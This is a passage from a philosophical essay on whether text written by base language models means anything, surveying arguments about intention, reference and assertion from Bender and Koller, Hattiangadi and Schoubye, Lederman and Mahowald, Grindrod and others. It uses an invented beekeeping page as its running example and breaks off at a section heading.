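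Šekrst also measured how often small base models describe themselves as AIs. Pythia-410M, which was trained on text collected before chatbots were common, did so in 62 of 42,500 continuations, and on inspection all 62 were accidental. The base version of OLMo 2 1B, which had newer training data, did so 765 times across its saved versions, and 74% of these followed a prompt that told a story about a chatbot. When the prompt only asked a question about inner life, the rate was 0.8%. These models seem to have learned how chatbots talk in stories without taking "I" to mean a chatbot elsewhere, though larger base models may behave differently.

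### When the output comes back as data

AI-generated text in the training data makes this evidence harder to interpret. Šekrst found no instance of "as an AI language model" in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's training data. The phrase appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer collection that approximates OLMo 2's training data, and about 2,660 times per billion in the example conversations used for OLMo 2's post-training.

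Contrary to Šekrst's expectation, the newer web data didn't teach OLMo 2 the standard disclaimers before post-training. Given "As an AI language model, I don't have", the final base version gave "access" a probability of 0.96 and "feelings" 0.0013. In the Dolma corpus, "I don't have access" is about 34 times as common as "I don't have feelings", so the model was largely following ordinary English. After the first stage of post-training, the probability of "feelings" rose to about 0.25.

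A base model trained on many more assistant transcripts could learn the assistants' disclaimers and preferences. If a coin toss in a text decided whether someone poisoned the water supply, the model might then give the poisoning outcome less than even odds, because similar situations in its training documents tend to turn out that way. Such a bias would no longer be good evidence that the network itself has a preference.

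There is also an argument that a predictor could come to act once its outputs return as training data. Suppose a model finds a good way to explain a formula. Students repeat the explanation, it gets into blogs and papers, and the next model trains on them. The computation that produced the explanation now predicts the data better than before, so training strengthens it. Over many rounds, training would favour computations that had made the world's text more like their own output. The network would then influence what it has to predict, which G. and Lindsey say it cannot do in ordinary pretraining. If the loop became fast enough, a network might also benefit from recognising which text was its own.

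The argument doesn't need the network to want anything, which limits what it can show about speaking. If one model writes "closed" too often in threads about mountain passes and its posts fill the web, the next model will be right to predict "closed" more often, even if neither model has any aim. Writing "closed" would be more like an action if a network did it to make later threads easier to predict, even in a thread where every driver had just said that the road was open.

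## Why do some hold that text with no intention behind it is meaningless?

Some linguists, philosophers and literary critics hold that text without an intention behind it means nothing, and a few deny that it even contains words. On their view, if nobody means the sentences on the bee page, they are meaningless, though they may seem to be meaningful English.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

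Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make the best-known argument of this kind about language models. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) Their target is any system whose only training is predicting text, so it includes base models. They distinguish form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which connects form to something outside language. If E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, meaning is a relation

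M ⊆ E × I

On this view, meaning is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that someone can use it to evoke. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. A second relation, C, pairs each expression with its standing meaning, which is the same whoever uses it. A listener works out the standing meaning and then infers the intent from what she knows about the speaker and the situation.

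In their main example, two people, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus who knows no English but is very good at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. He gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. He handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, he replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to reply that way to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has no useful advice.

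Bender and Koller conclude that nobody could learn either relation from the messages alone, however many there were. They compare the octopus to a network trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but never on what the programs do when they run. They admit that it would be unfair to ask this network to run a program, and say this is their point, because its training data lack the necessary information.

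Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller reply that a network could learn from these only if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. That seems too strict. When a line of code checks the value of add(3, 4), a network lowers its penalty by predicting 7, whether or not anyone has told it that the line is a test. Ordinary text also contains evidence of what people want. Using probes on a base network's activations, Kwon could tell whether the sender of a message wanted praise or criticism, which is hard to reconcile with Bender and Koller's claim that reconstructing intents from form alone is hopeless. Bender and Koller could still reply that the network has connected words about birdhouses only with other words, not with actual birdhouses.

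The argument has proved a poor forecast of what models can do. Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" They also argued that no pure language model could do simple arithmetic. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the blogger Gwern Branwen tried their prompts on GPT-3, which got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, gave reasonable advice about the bear. But the essay points out that Bender and Koller meant the octopus to illustrate what a model lacks, not to test for it.

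The essay also explains why a silly answer from a base model is weak evidence that the model lacks understanding. Allyson Ettinger asked BERT, a network that fills in missing words, to complete the sentence "A robin is not a", and its top two suggestions were "robin" and "bird". BERT was predicting the missing word, not judging whether the sentence was true. Similarly, a cry for help on the web may be a line from a story, so a villain's reply can be a good prediction of what comes next.

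### From learning to output

The octopus argument is about what a system can learn. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper that Bender wrote with several colleagues, makes a claim about what a system produces. Underwood (2023), in *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, quotes its contrast between human language, which people use to convey their communicative intents, and language "not grounded in communicative intent". To get from the claim about learning to the conclusion that a model's output is meaningless, we need two further assumptions:

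- A system that has not learned how expressions relate to intents cannot have communicative intentions of its own.
- Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has a communicative intention.

The assumption about learning is not true in general. A tourist in Tbilisi may show a taxi driver a card on which a hotel clerk has written "Please take me to the station" in Georgian. She can't read it, but she is certainly asking to go to the station. The assumption is more plausible for a network that has never learned what any expression in any language is for. But learning this would not give the network an intention. Someone trying out a new pen may write a sentence she understands perfectly without wanting to tell anybody anything.

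The octopus is also an odd model for a base network because he has an aim. He wants A to believe that B is still there, much as the forger wanted the heirs to believe that their aunt had written, but he doesn't know what the words mean. A base network seems to be the opposite, since it represents a good deal about what writers want but shows little sign of wanting anything itself.

Bender and Koller do lean towards the assumption about output. They write that the octopus's messages don't make sense, but that A can make sense of them. However, "Cool idea, great job!" has a standing meaning in English whoever sends it, and A relies on that meaning when she reads it. So by their own distinction between standing meaning and intent, the message can lack an intent without being meaningless.

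### A poem in the sand

An older argument from literary theory does not allow this distinction. In their 1982 essay "Against Theory", Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagine someone who finds a stanza of a Wordsworth poem written in the sand on a beach. A wave comes in, and when it recedes there is a second stanza. According to *Against Theory, now with bots!*, they allow only two kinds of explanation. Either an agent wrote the lines, such as a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or a mechanical process like erosion made the marks, in which case they are only "accidental likenesses of language".

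Knapp and Michaels hold that text with no intention behind it is meaningless because they think a text's meaning is simply what its author intends. In their view there is no language without intention, so whether computers can speak depends entirely on whether they can have intentions. Their example of the poem in the sand doesn't show whether they can. To apply the argument to a base model, one would have to show separately that the network has no intentions.

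Critical Inquiry, which had published Knapp and Michaels's essay, returned to it in *Again Theory* (2023), a forum on language models. Katz (2023), in *Presence in Language Learning Models*, found the essay an odd starting point, because from its perspective one can say only that a language model's texts aren't really texts. Underwood, however, argued in the forum that language models succeeded by imitating large bodies of writing rather than individual minds, and that this supports theorists such as Michel Foucault, who treated meaning as collective.

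However, Underwood also thinks authors turned out to be necessary. Models became more useful when developers trained them to distinguish their own words from the user's, which is part of how GPT-3 became ChatGPT. This makes a base model the better example of writing without an author. The example doesn't refute Knapp and Michaels, who could accept that accidental likenesses of language are sometimes extremely useful.

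Other critics don't share their intuition about the beach. *Against Theory, now with bots!* quotes the literary scholar Toril Moi, who says that we would recognise the words in the sand at once, and wonders how she is supposed to turn them back into marks. The essay replies that anyone who reads the marks is already treating them as intentional. But a reader can treat a text as intentional when it isn't, as when the driver takes ridgeline's post for the opinion of a man who doesn't exist.

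Hobbs, an AI researcher, makes a similar point in *Against Confusion* (1988). If Knapp and Michaels mean only that a reader has to imagine an intention, then "intentional" becomes another word for "interpretable", and their claim is trivial. In *What if?*, a reply to an essay Michaels published in December 2025, Bewes suggests that Michaels's idea of intention may now be broad enough to include every attempt to explain what a work means. If so, that idea would not help us decide whether anyone meant the bee page.

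Much of the example's force comes from coincidence. The sea has no connection with Wordsworth, so it could produce his poem only by a freak accident. A base model produces English because its developers trained it on English. If the waves had pressed a plank carved with the poem into the sand, most of us would say the poem was there, even though the waves intended nothing.

### Why a sentence might need a speaker's intention

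*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, by the philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye, defends the premise that literal meaning requires a speaker's intentions. Its case starts with ambiguity and doesn't rely on freak accidents. Suppose Sita sees something in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they think she is talking about sports equipment. Most people would still judge that what she said was false. Her intention apparently determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently. Pronouns work similarly. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either of them.

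These cases show only that an intention selects one meaning from several, so a sentence that nobody intended might be ambiguous rather than meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a more general argument. Sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves, and a given string could mean something different in each of infinitely many possible languages. Conventions give it a meaning in English, but something has to connect a particular use of the string to those conventions. For example, "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in Britain, but in Canada it is about footwear. They argue that the speaker's intention connects the use to the conventions.

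For those who hold this view, the intention need not be conscious. If Sita says "bat" because she is thinking of a flying mammal, they count that as an implicit intention. She also can't make words mean whatever she likes, because she needs some reason to expect her audience to understand her.

### Why a network might lack one

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think language models lack even implicit intentions. Tokens often don't correspond to meaningful units. The same kind of network can also learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye see no way for it to register that its numbers stand for language. They add that a model encodes the letters "bat" the same way whether the text is about an animal or a game.

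The last of these reasons is weak. A word starts with the same numbers each time, but the network then combines them with information from the surrounding text, so the later states for "bat" differ between a passage about a cave and one about a cricket match. Kwon's probes depended on such differences. But distinguishing the uses of a word isn't the same as intending one of them.

Their arguments from training and random choice are better. They say that if a model has any implicit intention, it is to predict a missing token. In training there is a real token to predict, but there is none when the network generates the bee page.

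To illustrate the role of chance, they imagine asking Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She remembers which train goes there and could word her answer in several ways, all with the same meaning. A network's possible answers needn't agree. On one run the bee page attributes the lost colonies to damp, and on another it might attribute them to mice. Neither version expresses a belief about what happened that winter, which is invented.

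### Borrowed names and the word "and"

People often succeed in referring to things they know very little about. Mandelkern and Linzen, whom Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, give the example of a student who has never heard of Peano and reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this to her teacher, her claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think that she can refer to him because she got the name from a community that uses it for him, and that a language model can do the same.

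Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name also requires an intention. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. To refer to the emperor, they must intend to use the name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some such intention may be necessary, but think it would be very slight and know of no clear argument that models can't have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with their reasons for denying that models have implicit intentions, so this part of their defence depends on those reasons.

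Cappelen and Dever instead propose an account of reference that doesn't require intentions, in which a name used by a system can refer to whatever was the main causal source of the information the system received about that name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the boxer Muhammad Ali was the main source of the system's information about the name, then the system will be talking about him even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score.

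Piantadosi and Hill replied to Bender and Koller in 2022 by questioning whether meaning has to come from contact with the world. According to conceptual role theories, a word gets its meaning from the part it plays in reasoning. The word "and" is the simplest case. You can infer "A and B" from the sentences A and B, and you can infer each of them from "A and B". If a model's text follows these rules, perhaps its "and" means what ours does. A model might recover the meanings of many other words from how they relate to each other.

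Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electronic circuit can follow the same pattern. An AND gate gives a high voltage only if both inputs are high, and nobody thinks it is joining sentences. They argue that the pattern amounts to "and" only if the things on either side express propositions, and that a model's sentences don't.

This argument is persuasive about a single gate, but it assumes that the rest of the model's sentences are meaningless, which Piantadosi and Hill dispute. A defender of their view could say that "hive", "damp", "floor" and "February" constrain each other far more tightly than two voltages do. But even a good conceptual role theory would explain only why the bee page makes sense. It wouldn't show that the page has a speaker, because a word can have a role in reasoning without anyone using it to tell us something.

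### Reading the bee page as if someone wrote it

People understand a model's text and learn from it, which is strange if the text is meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like writing. If the trail looks like the sentence about the bat, Sita will probably read it as English, even if she watched the ant make it. In effect, she pretends that a competent speaker produced it. They call the result ersatz meaning.

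Ersatz meaning can lead to real knowledge. If you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it produces a sentence about bats, you will assume the sentence is about animals, because otherwise it would be irrelevant and obviously false, and you will probably learn something true. Taking it as a sentence about baseball bats would be unhelpful, but on this view it wouldn't be a misunderstanding, because the sentence had no meaning to understand.

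On the bee page, the narrator says "I lost both colonies by February". If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, no intention of the network's makes these colonies of bees rather than overseas possessions. We can't choose between the two interpretations by asking which would teach us more, because the sentence isn't true on either. The narrator never had bees or overseas possessions. We still take the sentence to be about bees. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can explain this by saying that we imagine a competent writer, who would mean bees on a page about beekeeping.

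Their explanation fits the experience of reading the page quite well. But it also implies that someone who thought the narrator had lost two overseas colonies would not have misread the page, only departed from a pretence that other readers share. That is harder to accept, because a teacher would mark his answer wrong, and she wouldn't change the mark on learning that a base model had written the page.

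The advice about tilting hives is easier for them to deal with because, like Mallory, they think readers can learn from text that is literally meaningless. They deny that such knowledge comes from testimony, but leave open how it does arise.

### Slips, recitation and automatic notices

The claim that meaning requires an intention may rule out too much, because people also produce words that don't match their intentions. Suppose a real beekeeper tells a pupil to tilt the hive backward when she means forward. A pupil who tilts it backward has followed her instructions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that convention limits what she can mean by a word. But then convention has given "backward" its meaning despite her specific intention, and the only intention that still contributes to the meaning is her general one to speak English. That is close to the slight intention that Mandelkern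 and Linzen had in mind.

Hobbs gives the example of a New York Times article about Pioneer 10. The article should have said that the spacecraft carried a message in the form of a plaque, but the newspaper printed "plague". The sentence is funny because it means something that nobody intended.

Recitation is less of a problem. A child who says a Latin grace without understanding it can intend her words to mean whatever they mean to the adults, as the student does with Peano's name. A patient who mumbles the same grace as an anaesthetic wears off may intend nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye might compare him to a photocopier, since they accept that a copy of a book is meaningful if the machine preserves what the author wrote. The bee page doesn't preserve any particular beekeeper's text.

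Automatic notices usually have someone's intention behind them. If a station display shows that the 9:14 is twelve minutes late, the railway intended passengers to believe whatever delay the display shows. Hobbs's example of a pocket calculator is harder to explain this way. He types in 1129.35 − 959.47 and gets 169.88, the answer to a problem the designer almost certainly never considered. Hobbs denies that anyone intended this text, yet he could enter the figure on his tax return and be legally responsible for it.

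One can reply that the designer intended, in general, for the digits to give the answer. This preserves the claim that meaning requires an intention, but only if the intention can be someone else's, formed years earlier and about outputs nobody foresaw. The reply still wouldn't cover most base models. A railway wants passengers to believe its displays, but a developer can train a base model to predict text well without intending anyone to believe what it writes about bees.

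Hobbs doesn't think every string of words is a text. If a program that printed random English words produced "Ronald Reagan is a communist", he wouldn't believe it, and he thinks it reasonable to say the output isn't a text. By his account, neither this program nor the calculator has intentions, so something else must distinguish them, perhaps whether people can rely on their output. The bee page falls between the two, because a reader can rely on its advice about tilting but not on its report of two dead colonies.

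### Why the argument is strongest for base models

Hattiangadi and Schoubye mainly discuss chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and regard post-training as largely more of the same prediction. But post-training can reward a reply because a person found it informative, and someone who thinks that chatbots intend to inform people can at least point to this. Pretraining has no equivalent, because it involves no readers and its penalty ignores whether a word would help or mislead anyone.

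Bender and Koller also limit their argument to systems trained only on form, and they accept that a system could learn some aspects of meaning from data that contain more than form. Denying that a base model has communicative intentions is therefore easier than denying that a chatbot has them. But the argument also assumes that words mean nothing without such an intention, and this is no more plausible for a base model than for the patient mumbling grace.

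## How could the text have meaning if nobody means anything by it?

A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare still has meaning, even though the photocopier intends nothing. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask how far this point extends. They develop the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a cultural technology, like libraries and printing presses. Their version, bibliotechnism, adds that the models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If so, any meaning in the bee page must come from earlier text that somebody did mean.

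### From the photocopier to the base model

When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", her word refers to the poet. Lederman and Mahowald call this basic reference. The same word in a printed copy of her book refers to him derivatively, because a chain of causes connects it to what she wrote. Nobody has to supervise that chain. If a loose page blows into a faulty photocopier and the machine copies it by accident, the name on the copy still refers to the poet, and the sentences keep their meaning.

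An n-gram model is a simple language model that picks each word according to what followed the previous n − 1 words in its data. If n is 1,000, almost no stretch of 999 words occurs twice, so the model can only reproduce whatever came next in the original. Its output is in effect a photocopy, and has derivative meaning for the same reason a photocopy does.

If n is 1, the model copies a word from a random place in its data, then another, without regard to the first. Each word is still a copy, so "Shakespeare" refers to Shakespeare, but the model will hardly ever write a sentence. Even if each of the five words in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" made up a thousandth of the data, the model would produce them in that order only once in 10^15 attempts. Lederman and Mahowald judge that the string would mean nothing as a whole, although each word would mean something. It lacks the "glue" of a sentence,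 because nothing in the source text explains why these words appear together.

A model that chooses each word based only on the previous one is harder to judge. It may write "Shakespeare wrote plays" because "wrote" often follows "Shakespeare" and "plays" often follows "wrote". But "plays" is connected to "Shakespeare" only through the verb, and the model would have been just as likely to write it after "My niece wrote". Lederman and Mahowald think longer sentences produced this way are probably not meaningful either.

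They then imagine a program that takes a real sentence and replaces each name with a random name from its data. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody has written or thought this before, but it is false, and a sentence has to mean something to be false. The name and the rest of the sentence come from different places, but the words fit together because the program always preserves the sentence's structure.

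To decide when a program carries enough over from its source, Lederman and Mahowald offer a rough test, which asks two questions about a property P:

1. If the source text had P, would the program reliably produce text that has P?
2. If the source text lacked P, would the program reliably produce text that lacks P?

The name-swapping program passes when P is grammatical structure. But grammar isn't enough in general, because "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical and means nothing. The proposed alternative is intelligibility. A string is intelligible in English if someone could understand an instance of it according to the conventions of English. Even a sentence that the wind happened to write in sand is intelligible by this definition, so a string needs more than intelligibility to be meaningful. Its words must also descend from words that somebody meant.

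A base model passes both parts of the test. After training on ordinary web pages, it writes pages that people can follow, and if its developers had shuffled the words on each page before training, it would write pages of shuffled words. On this account the bee page has derivative meaning, although no beekeeper wrote it. The model learned "hive" and "damp" from people who wrote about hives and damp, and its sentences are coherent because theirs were. Truth isn't part of the test, so it doesn't matter that the slope and the colonies never existed.

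Strictly, the network passes only together with a way of drawing tokens. Whoever runs the program can flatten the probabilities until every token is almost equally likely. The same network will then produce a jumble, and a readable sentence in it would be a fluke again.

Derivative meaning should also survive repeated copying. If some of the training data came from an older model, the new model's words still derive from people, but through more steps, like a photocopy of a photocopy.

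Someone who thinks the bee page is meaningless has to say where in this series of machines the text stops having meaning. They could point out that the name-swapping program starts from a sentence that a person asserted, whereas nobody ever asserted anything about these two colonies. That is a good reason to deny that anyone claimed the colonies died, but a weaker reason to deny that the sentence means they died, since nobody had asserted anything about Plato and 1564 either.

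### Names with no ancestry

Copying can't explain how a newly invented name refers to someone. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and state true facts using the name. The full prompt, which they printed in an earlier version of the paper, also told the model never to reveal the person, because the user would try to guess. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror, and died in the reaction that ended it. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But if the model made the name up, no earlier use of it referred to him, so the model's use can't have inherited its reference from one.

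In a second task, which is even harder to explain by copying, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names parts of it, and then uses the names to describe it. No earlier text can have referred to those parts, because the picture didn't exist until the model drew it. Lederman and Mahowald expect current models to be able to do this.

Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. On a standard theory, which they take from Kripke, a person introduces a name by intending to use it for something. Anyone who denies that models have intentions must therefore explain the name's reference by someone else's intentions, find a theory of naming that doesn't require intentions, or deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anybody. They have some sympathy with the denial, but it means treating apparently meaningful text as meaningless. They doubt that the intentions of developers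 or users can explain the reference in every case. They find an appeal to readers more promising. Perhaps the name refers to Robespierre because readers could learn about him by taking it that way. However, if a species of frog evolved to croak something like "rain" on nights before rain, people could learn about the weather from the croak, but it still wouldn't be an English word.

The problem disappears if the model has intentions of its own. According to interpretationism, which Lederman and Mahowald associate with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, applies in a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. Gravity predicts an apple's fall much better than a desire to reach the ground would. But to predict whether a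 friend will buy a coffee, knowing that she wants one is far more practical than tracking her atoms. Interpretationism doesn't require consciousness or any particular inner mechanism, so it can allow that spiders and fish have beliefs.

It often seems easiest to predict what a language model will write by attributing beliefs to it. If a prompt says that Lu is a professor of French history, a model may add that Lu holds office hours and reads French. The complete explanation involves the training data and a vast number of parameters, but someone who supposes that the model believes Lu is a professor can quickly make much the same predictions. An interpretationist can similarly say that the model intends the invented name "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, and Kripke's theory then applies unchanged. Because attitudes such as beliefs and intentions easily explain how invented names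 refer, and the alternatives struggle to, Lederman and Mahowald count these names as some evidence that models have attitudes.

### Does the name belong to the network or a character?

GPT-4 had been through post-training, but Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that models without it could also do the task well enough. That seems likely, though a base model would do it by continuing a document. The prompt might be the start of a transcript in which a player called Dana makes up names for historical figures and her friends try to guess who each name refers to. If the continuation describes Marion Starlight, the easiest way to predict the rest is to suppose that Dana has Robespierre in mind.

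This explanation doesn't apply to the network, because the network also writes the friends' wrong guesses. Likewise, if we attributed ridgeline's belief about the pass to the network, we would predict marta_k's posts badly. Lederman and Mahowald accept that a system whose answers were radically inconsistent on every subject would have no beliefs. A base model isn't that inconsistent, since nearly all its characters write as if Paris were in France, and an interpretationist might credit the network with a few such beliefs. But the intention to call Robespierre "Marion Starlight" explains only what Dana says.

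Interpretationism probably doesn't give Dana a real intention either. Hamlet's behaviour also makes good sense in terms of beliefs and desires, but no real person is behaving that way. An interpretationist could answer that Dana's case involves a real process, the network working through this transcript. But the same process produces Dana's friends, so the interpretationist would have to identify which part of it is Dana.

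This task is also a guessing game, so we can regenerate the final reveal, as with the canoe. Louis Antoine de Saint-Just fits much of the description, since he sat on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined on the same day. If he were the answer in some of the new reveals, it would be hard to argue that the model had meant Robespierre all along.

The picture is a better case for the network because it involves no hidden choice. If the text says that the tallest tree is called Oswin, anyone can find Oswin in the drawing. But for the same reason, the drawing and the description might be enough to make the name refer to that tree, even if nobody intended it to.

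Most names that a base model invents don't raise the problem. If the narrator of the bee page calls one of the hives the Duchess, there is no real hive for the name to refer to, and the naming happens only within the page.

### Using words that already belong to a language

The argument from copying is one way to explain how words can refer without help from the system that produces them. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, offer another in reply to the objection that a network trained on text has access only to form. They argue that the strings in its data are forms with a history, and that this history can connect them to things in the world even if the network can't detect the connection.

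Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points to an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches. The philosopher Hilary Putnam explained this partly by pointing out that ordinary speakers defer to people who know about trees. The word's history in the speaker's community also matters, and an ant whose trail spells "beech" has no part in that history.

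For Mandelkern and Linzen, the main question is therefore whether a language model belongs to a speech community. They don't claim to settle it, but they think systems such as ChatGPT look more like members than ants do, because they use language and interact in fairly ordinary ways. They imagine a man called Izzy who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with only a screen for sending and receiving text. He becomes fluent and writes messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that his words refer to things outside the chamber, though he has never encountered any of them.

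Both comparisons fit base models less well. Izzy sends his plea to somebody and waits for help, whereas a base model might write the same plea and then go on to write the rescuer's reply. It uses the community's words but has no fixed role in the community's conversations. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that a model's words might refer even if the model isn't a member of the community, and mention Lederman and Mahowald's account as one way this could happen.

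In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) asks what it takes to use a word of an existing language. Philosophers usually ask whether a model meets the conditions for a mental state to be about something, and he thinks this applies the wrong kind of theory. People may have needed intentions to set up the conventions of English, but it doesn't follow that everyone who uses a convention needs the same intentions every time.

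Grindrod illustrates this with Gareth Evans's account of names. People who have dealings with the bearer of a name are producers, because they can add to what their community associates with the name. Everyone else is a consumer. We are all consumers of the name "Aristotle", yet we still use it to refer to Aristotle. A base model would be a consumer of every name it uses. In support, Grindrod cites promising early results from pretrained models such as BERT and GPT-2 on tasks that involve recognising whether a name stands for a person, place or organisation.

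Evans required a speaker to intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly to settle which of several uses of a name applied. Grindrod considers a version without this requirement, in which later text can settle which use applies. On the bee page, the sentence after "colonies" is about tilting hives, so under this version the word would refer to colonies of bees whether or not anybody intended it.

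Grindrod reaches a similar result with the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory, which explains the function of a word or grammatical form by why people keep reproducing it. People keep making statements because statements give hearers beliefs, often true ones, which benefits both speaker and hearer. A new statement has the same function because it descends from earlier ones, even if it produces no belief or its producer doesn't intend it to. Grindrod thinks a language model's sentences belong to this lineage because training has made the model sensitive to the circumstances in which people found each form worth using. A model that looks back only one word lacks this sensitivity.

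On Millikan's theory, the function of "I tilt every hive forward now" on the bee page is to inform readers. Grice would ask who intends to inform them. If Grindrod is right, the sentence can have this function even if nobody does, which may be part of why we seem to be told something when we read the page.

### Selecting a word without intending it

Stone and Stojnić go further in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, published in June 2026. They argue that intentions don't even determine which words a person has produced. When someone says "rats" but means to say "cats", the thought of a cat activates several related words in her memory, and she produces the wrong one.

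According to Stone and Stojnić, her word was "rats" because her language system selected that item, and because the item goes back through a chain of speakers to the people who first used it. A network can meet these conditions without having a mind. Its internal states for "racket" differ between passages about tennis and passages about noise, so they can indicate which word it has selected. The same is true for the two kinds of "bat".

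This directly answers the argument that only a speaker's intention can connect a string with one of its possible meanings. Stone and Stojnić also compare a language model to a chess program, whose moves are moves in chess even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules. The comparison is imperfect because people wrote the chess program to play chess, whereas pretraining sets a network to predict text.

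Stone and Stojnić apply the same approach to invented names. If a friend playing the Marion Starlight game gives the same description but is thinking of the politician Paul Barras, whose life the friend has misremembered, they hold that the text is still about Robespierre. Likewise, if the friend draws a rooster and a frog and writes "Ted is the rooster", Ted is the rooster, even if the friend meant to name the frog Ted.

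If Stone and Stojnić are right, inventing a name is no longer evidence of an intention. But their judgment about Barras is open to doubt. The friend may have been talking about Barras and got the facts wrong, just as the student who credited Peano with Gödel's proof was still talking about Peano. Stone and Stojnić can reply that "Peano" already had a history, while a new name has only the circumstances and the text in which it appears. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes the reference of a new name depend on how well the text describes someone. If a base model's description fitted Robespierre and Saint-Just equally well, there might be no fact about which of them the name referred to.

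### A standard of success outside the text

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how a language model's internal states could be about things in the world, and how its output could then have meaning independently of what readers project onto it. In a later post for the Brains Blog, they summarise their answer as two conditions. An internal state must carry information about the thing it represents, perhaps by a long and indirect route. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state because carrying this information helped the system succeed.

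Pretraining gives a network information about the world, because people who live in the world wrote the text. It is less clear that pretraining selects the network's states for carrying that information, since the penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true. In post-training, developers can reward accurate answers, and success then depends on how the world is. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore base their main case on post-training.

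They make a tentative exception for areas with strict rules, such as board games. A model trained only to predict legal moves can develop internal states that track the position on the board and affect the model's output. Training favours these states because they help the model predict the next move.

This exception might extend well beyond games. A network that predicts tide tables will do better if its states carry information about the tides. Wherever people write accurately, some information about the world helps a network predict the text. But Grindrod imagines training a network on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions don't refer to anything. The network would probably learn to predict this language well, so success at prediction can't by itself show that a network's states are about the world.

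Grindrod objects to giving post-training such a decisive role, as do Lederman and Mahowald. Base models already produce apparently meaningful text, and Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure should make the difference. The objection isn't conclusive, since a small step can have a large effect, as when a signature makes a contract binding. But it suggests that the meaning of the text and the content of the network's states are separate matters. A photocopy of a page about bees refers to bees although nothing in the photocopier represents them. Similarly, the model's bee page could be about hives even if no state of the network is. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves raise the possibility that a network's states have content that doesn't match human concepts.

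### Where the word "I" gets its reference

A meaningful sentence still doesn't need a speaker, and several of these accounts are explicit about this. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't address whether models perform linguistic acts, and Grindrod also leaves speech acts aside. Stone and Stojnić say that a chatbot's output can be meaningful without the chatbot having said or meant anything.

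The gap matters for the word "I". Lederman and Mahowald's explanation of how copied proper names keep their reference works because "Shakespeare" refers to the same man in a thousand biographies. But "I" refers to a thousand different people in a thousand beekeepers' web pages, so the "I" of the bee page can't inherit its reference from all of them. More plausibly, it inherits the rule that "I" stands for whoever is speaking or writing. This rule picks out the diarist on a photocopied page of a diary, but on the bee page it picks out a narrator who exists only on the page.

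People also produce sentences they don't mean, but we can usually ask them what happened. Stone and Stojnić describe a doctor who accidentally sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm", which he meant for his child. The nurse tests a patient and can fairly say that she was following the doctor's instructions. She understood the message in a way he never intended, but he sent it, and he will have to explain the mistake. If a base model wrote the same message in an invented exchange between a doctor and a nurse, the English would be just as clear, but there would be no doctor to explain it.

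## Does a base model assert anything when it continues a document?

To assert a sentence, someone has to put it forward as true and become answerable for it. Nobody asserts the sentences in a grammar exercise, even if they are all meaningful. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) propose two requirements for any asserter, human or not. Its outputs must have the function of describing the world, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They argue that a base model's outputs do not have this descriptive function. The outputs of some fine-tuned models may have it, but Butlin and Viebahn think nobody can sanction those models.

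### Function and sanction

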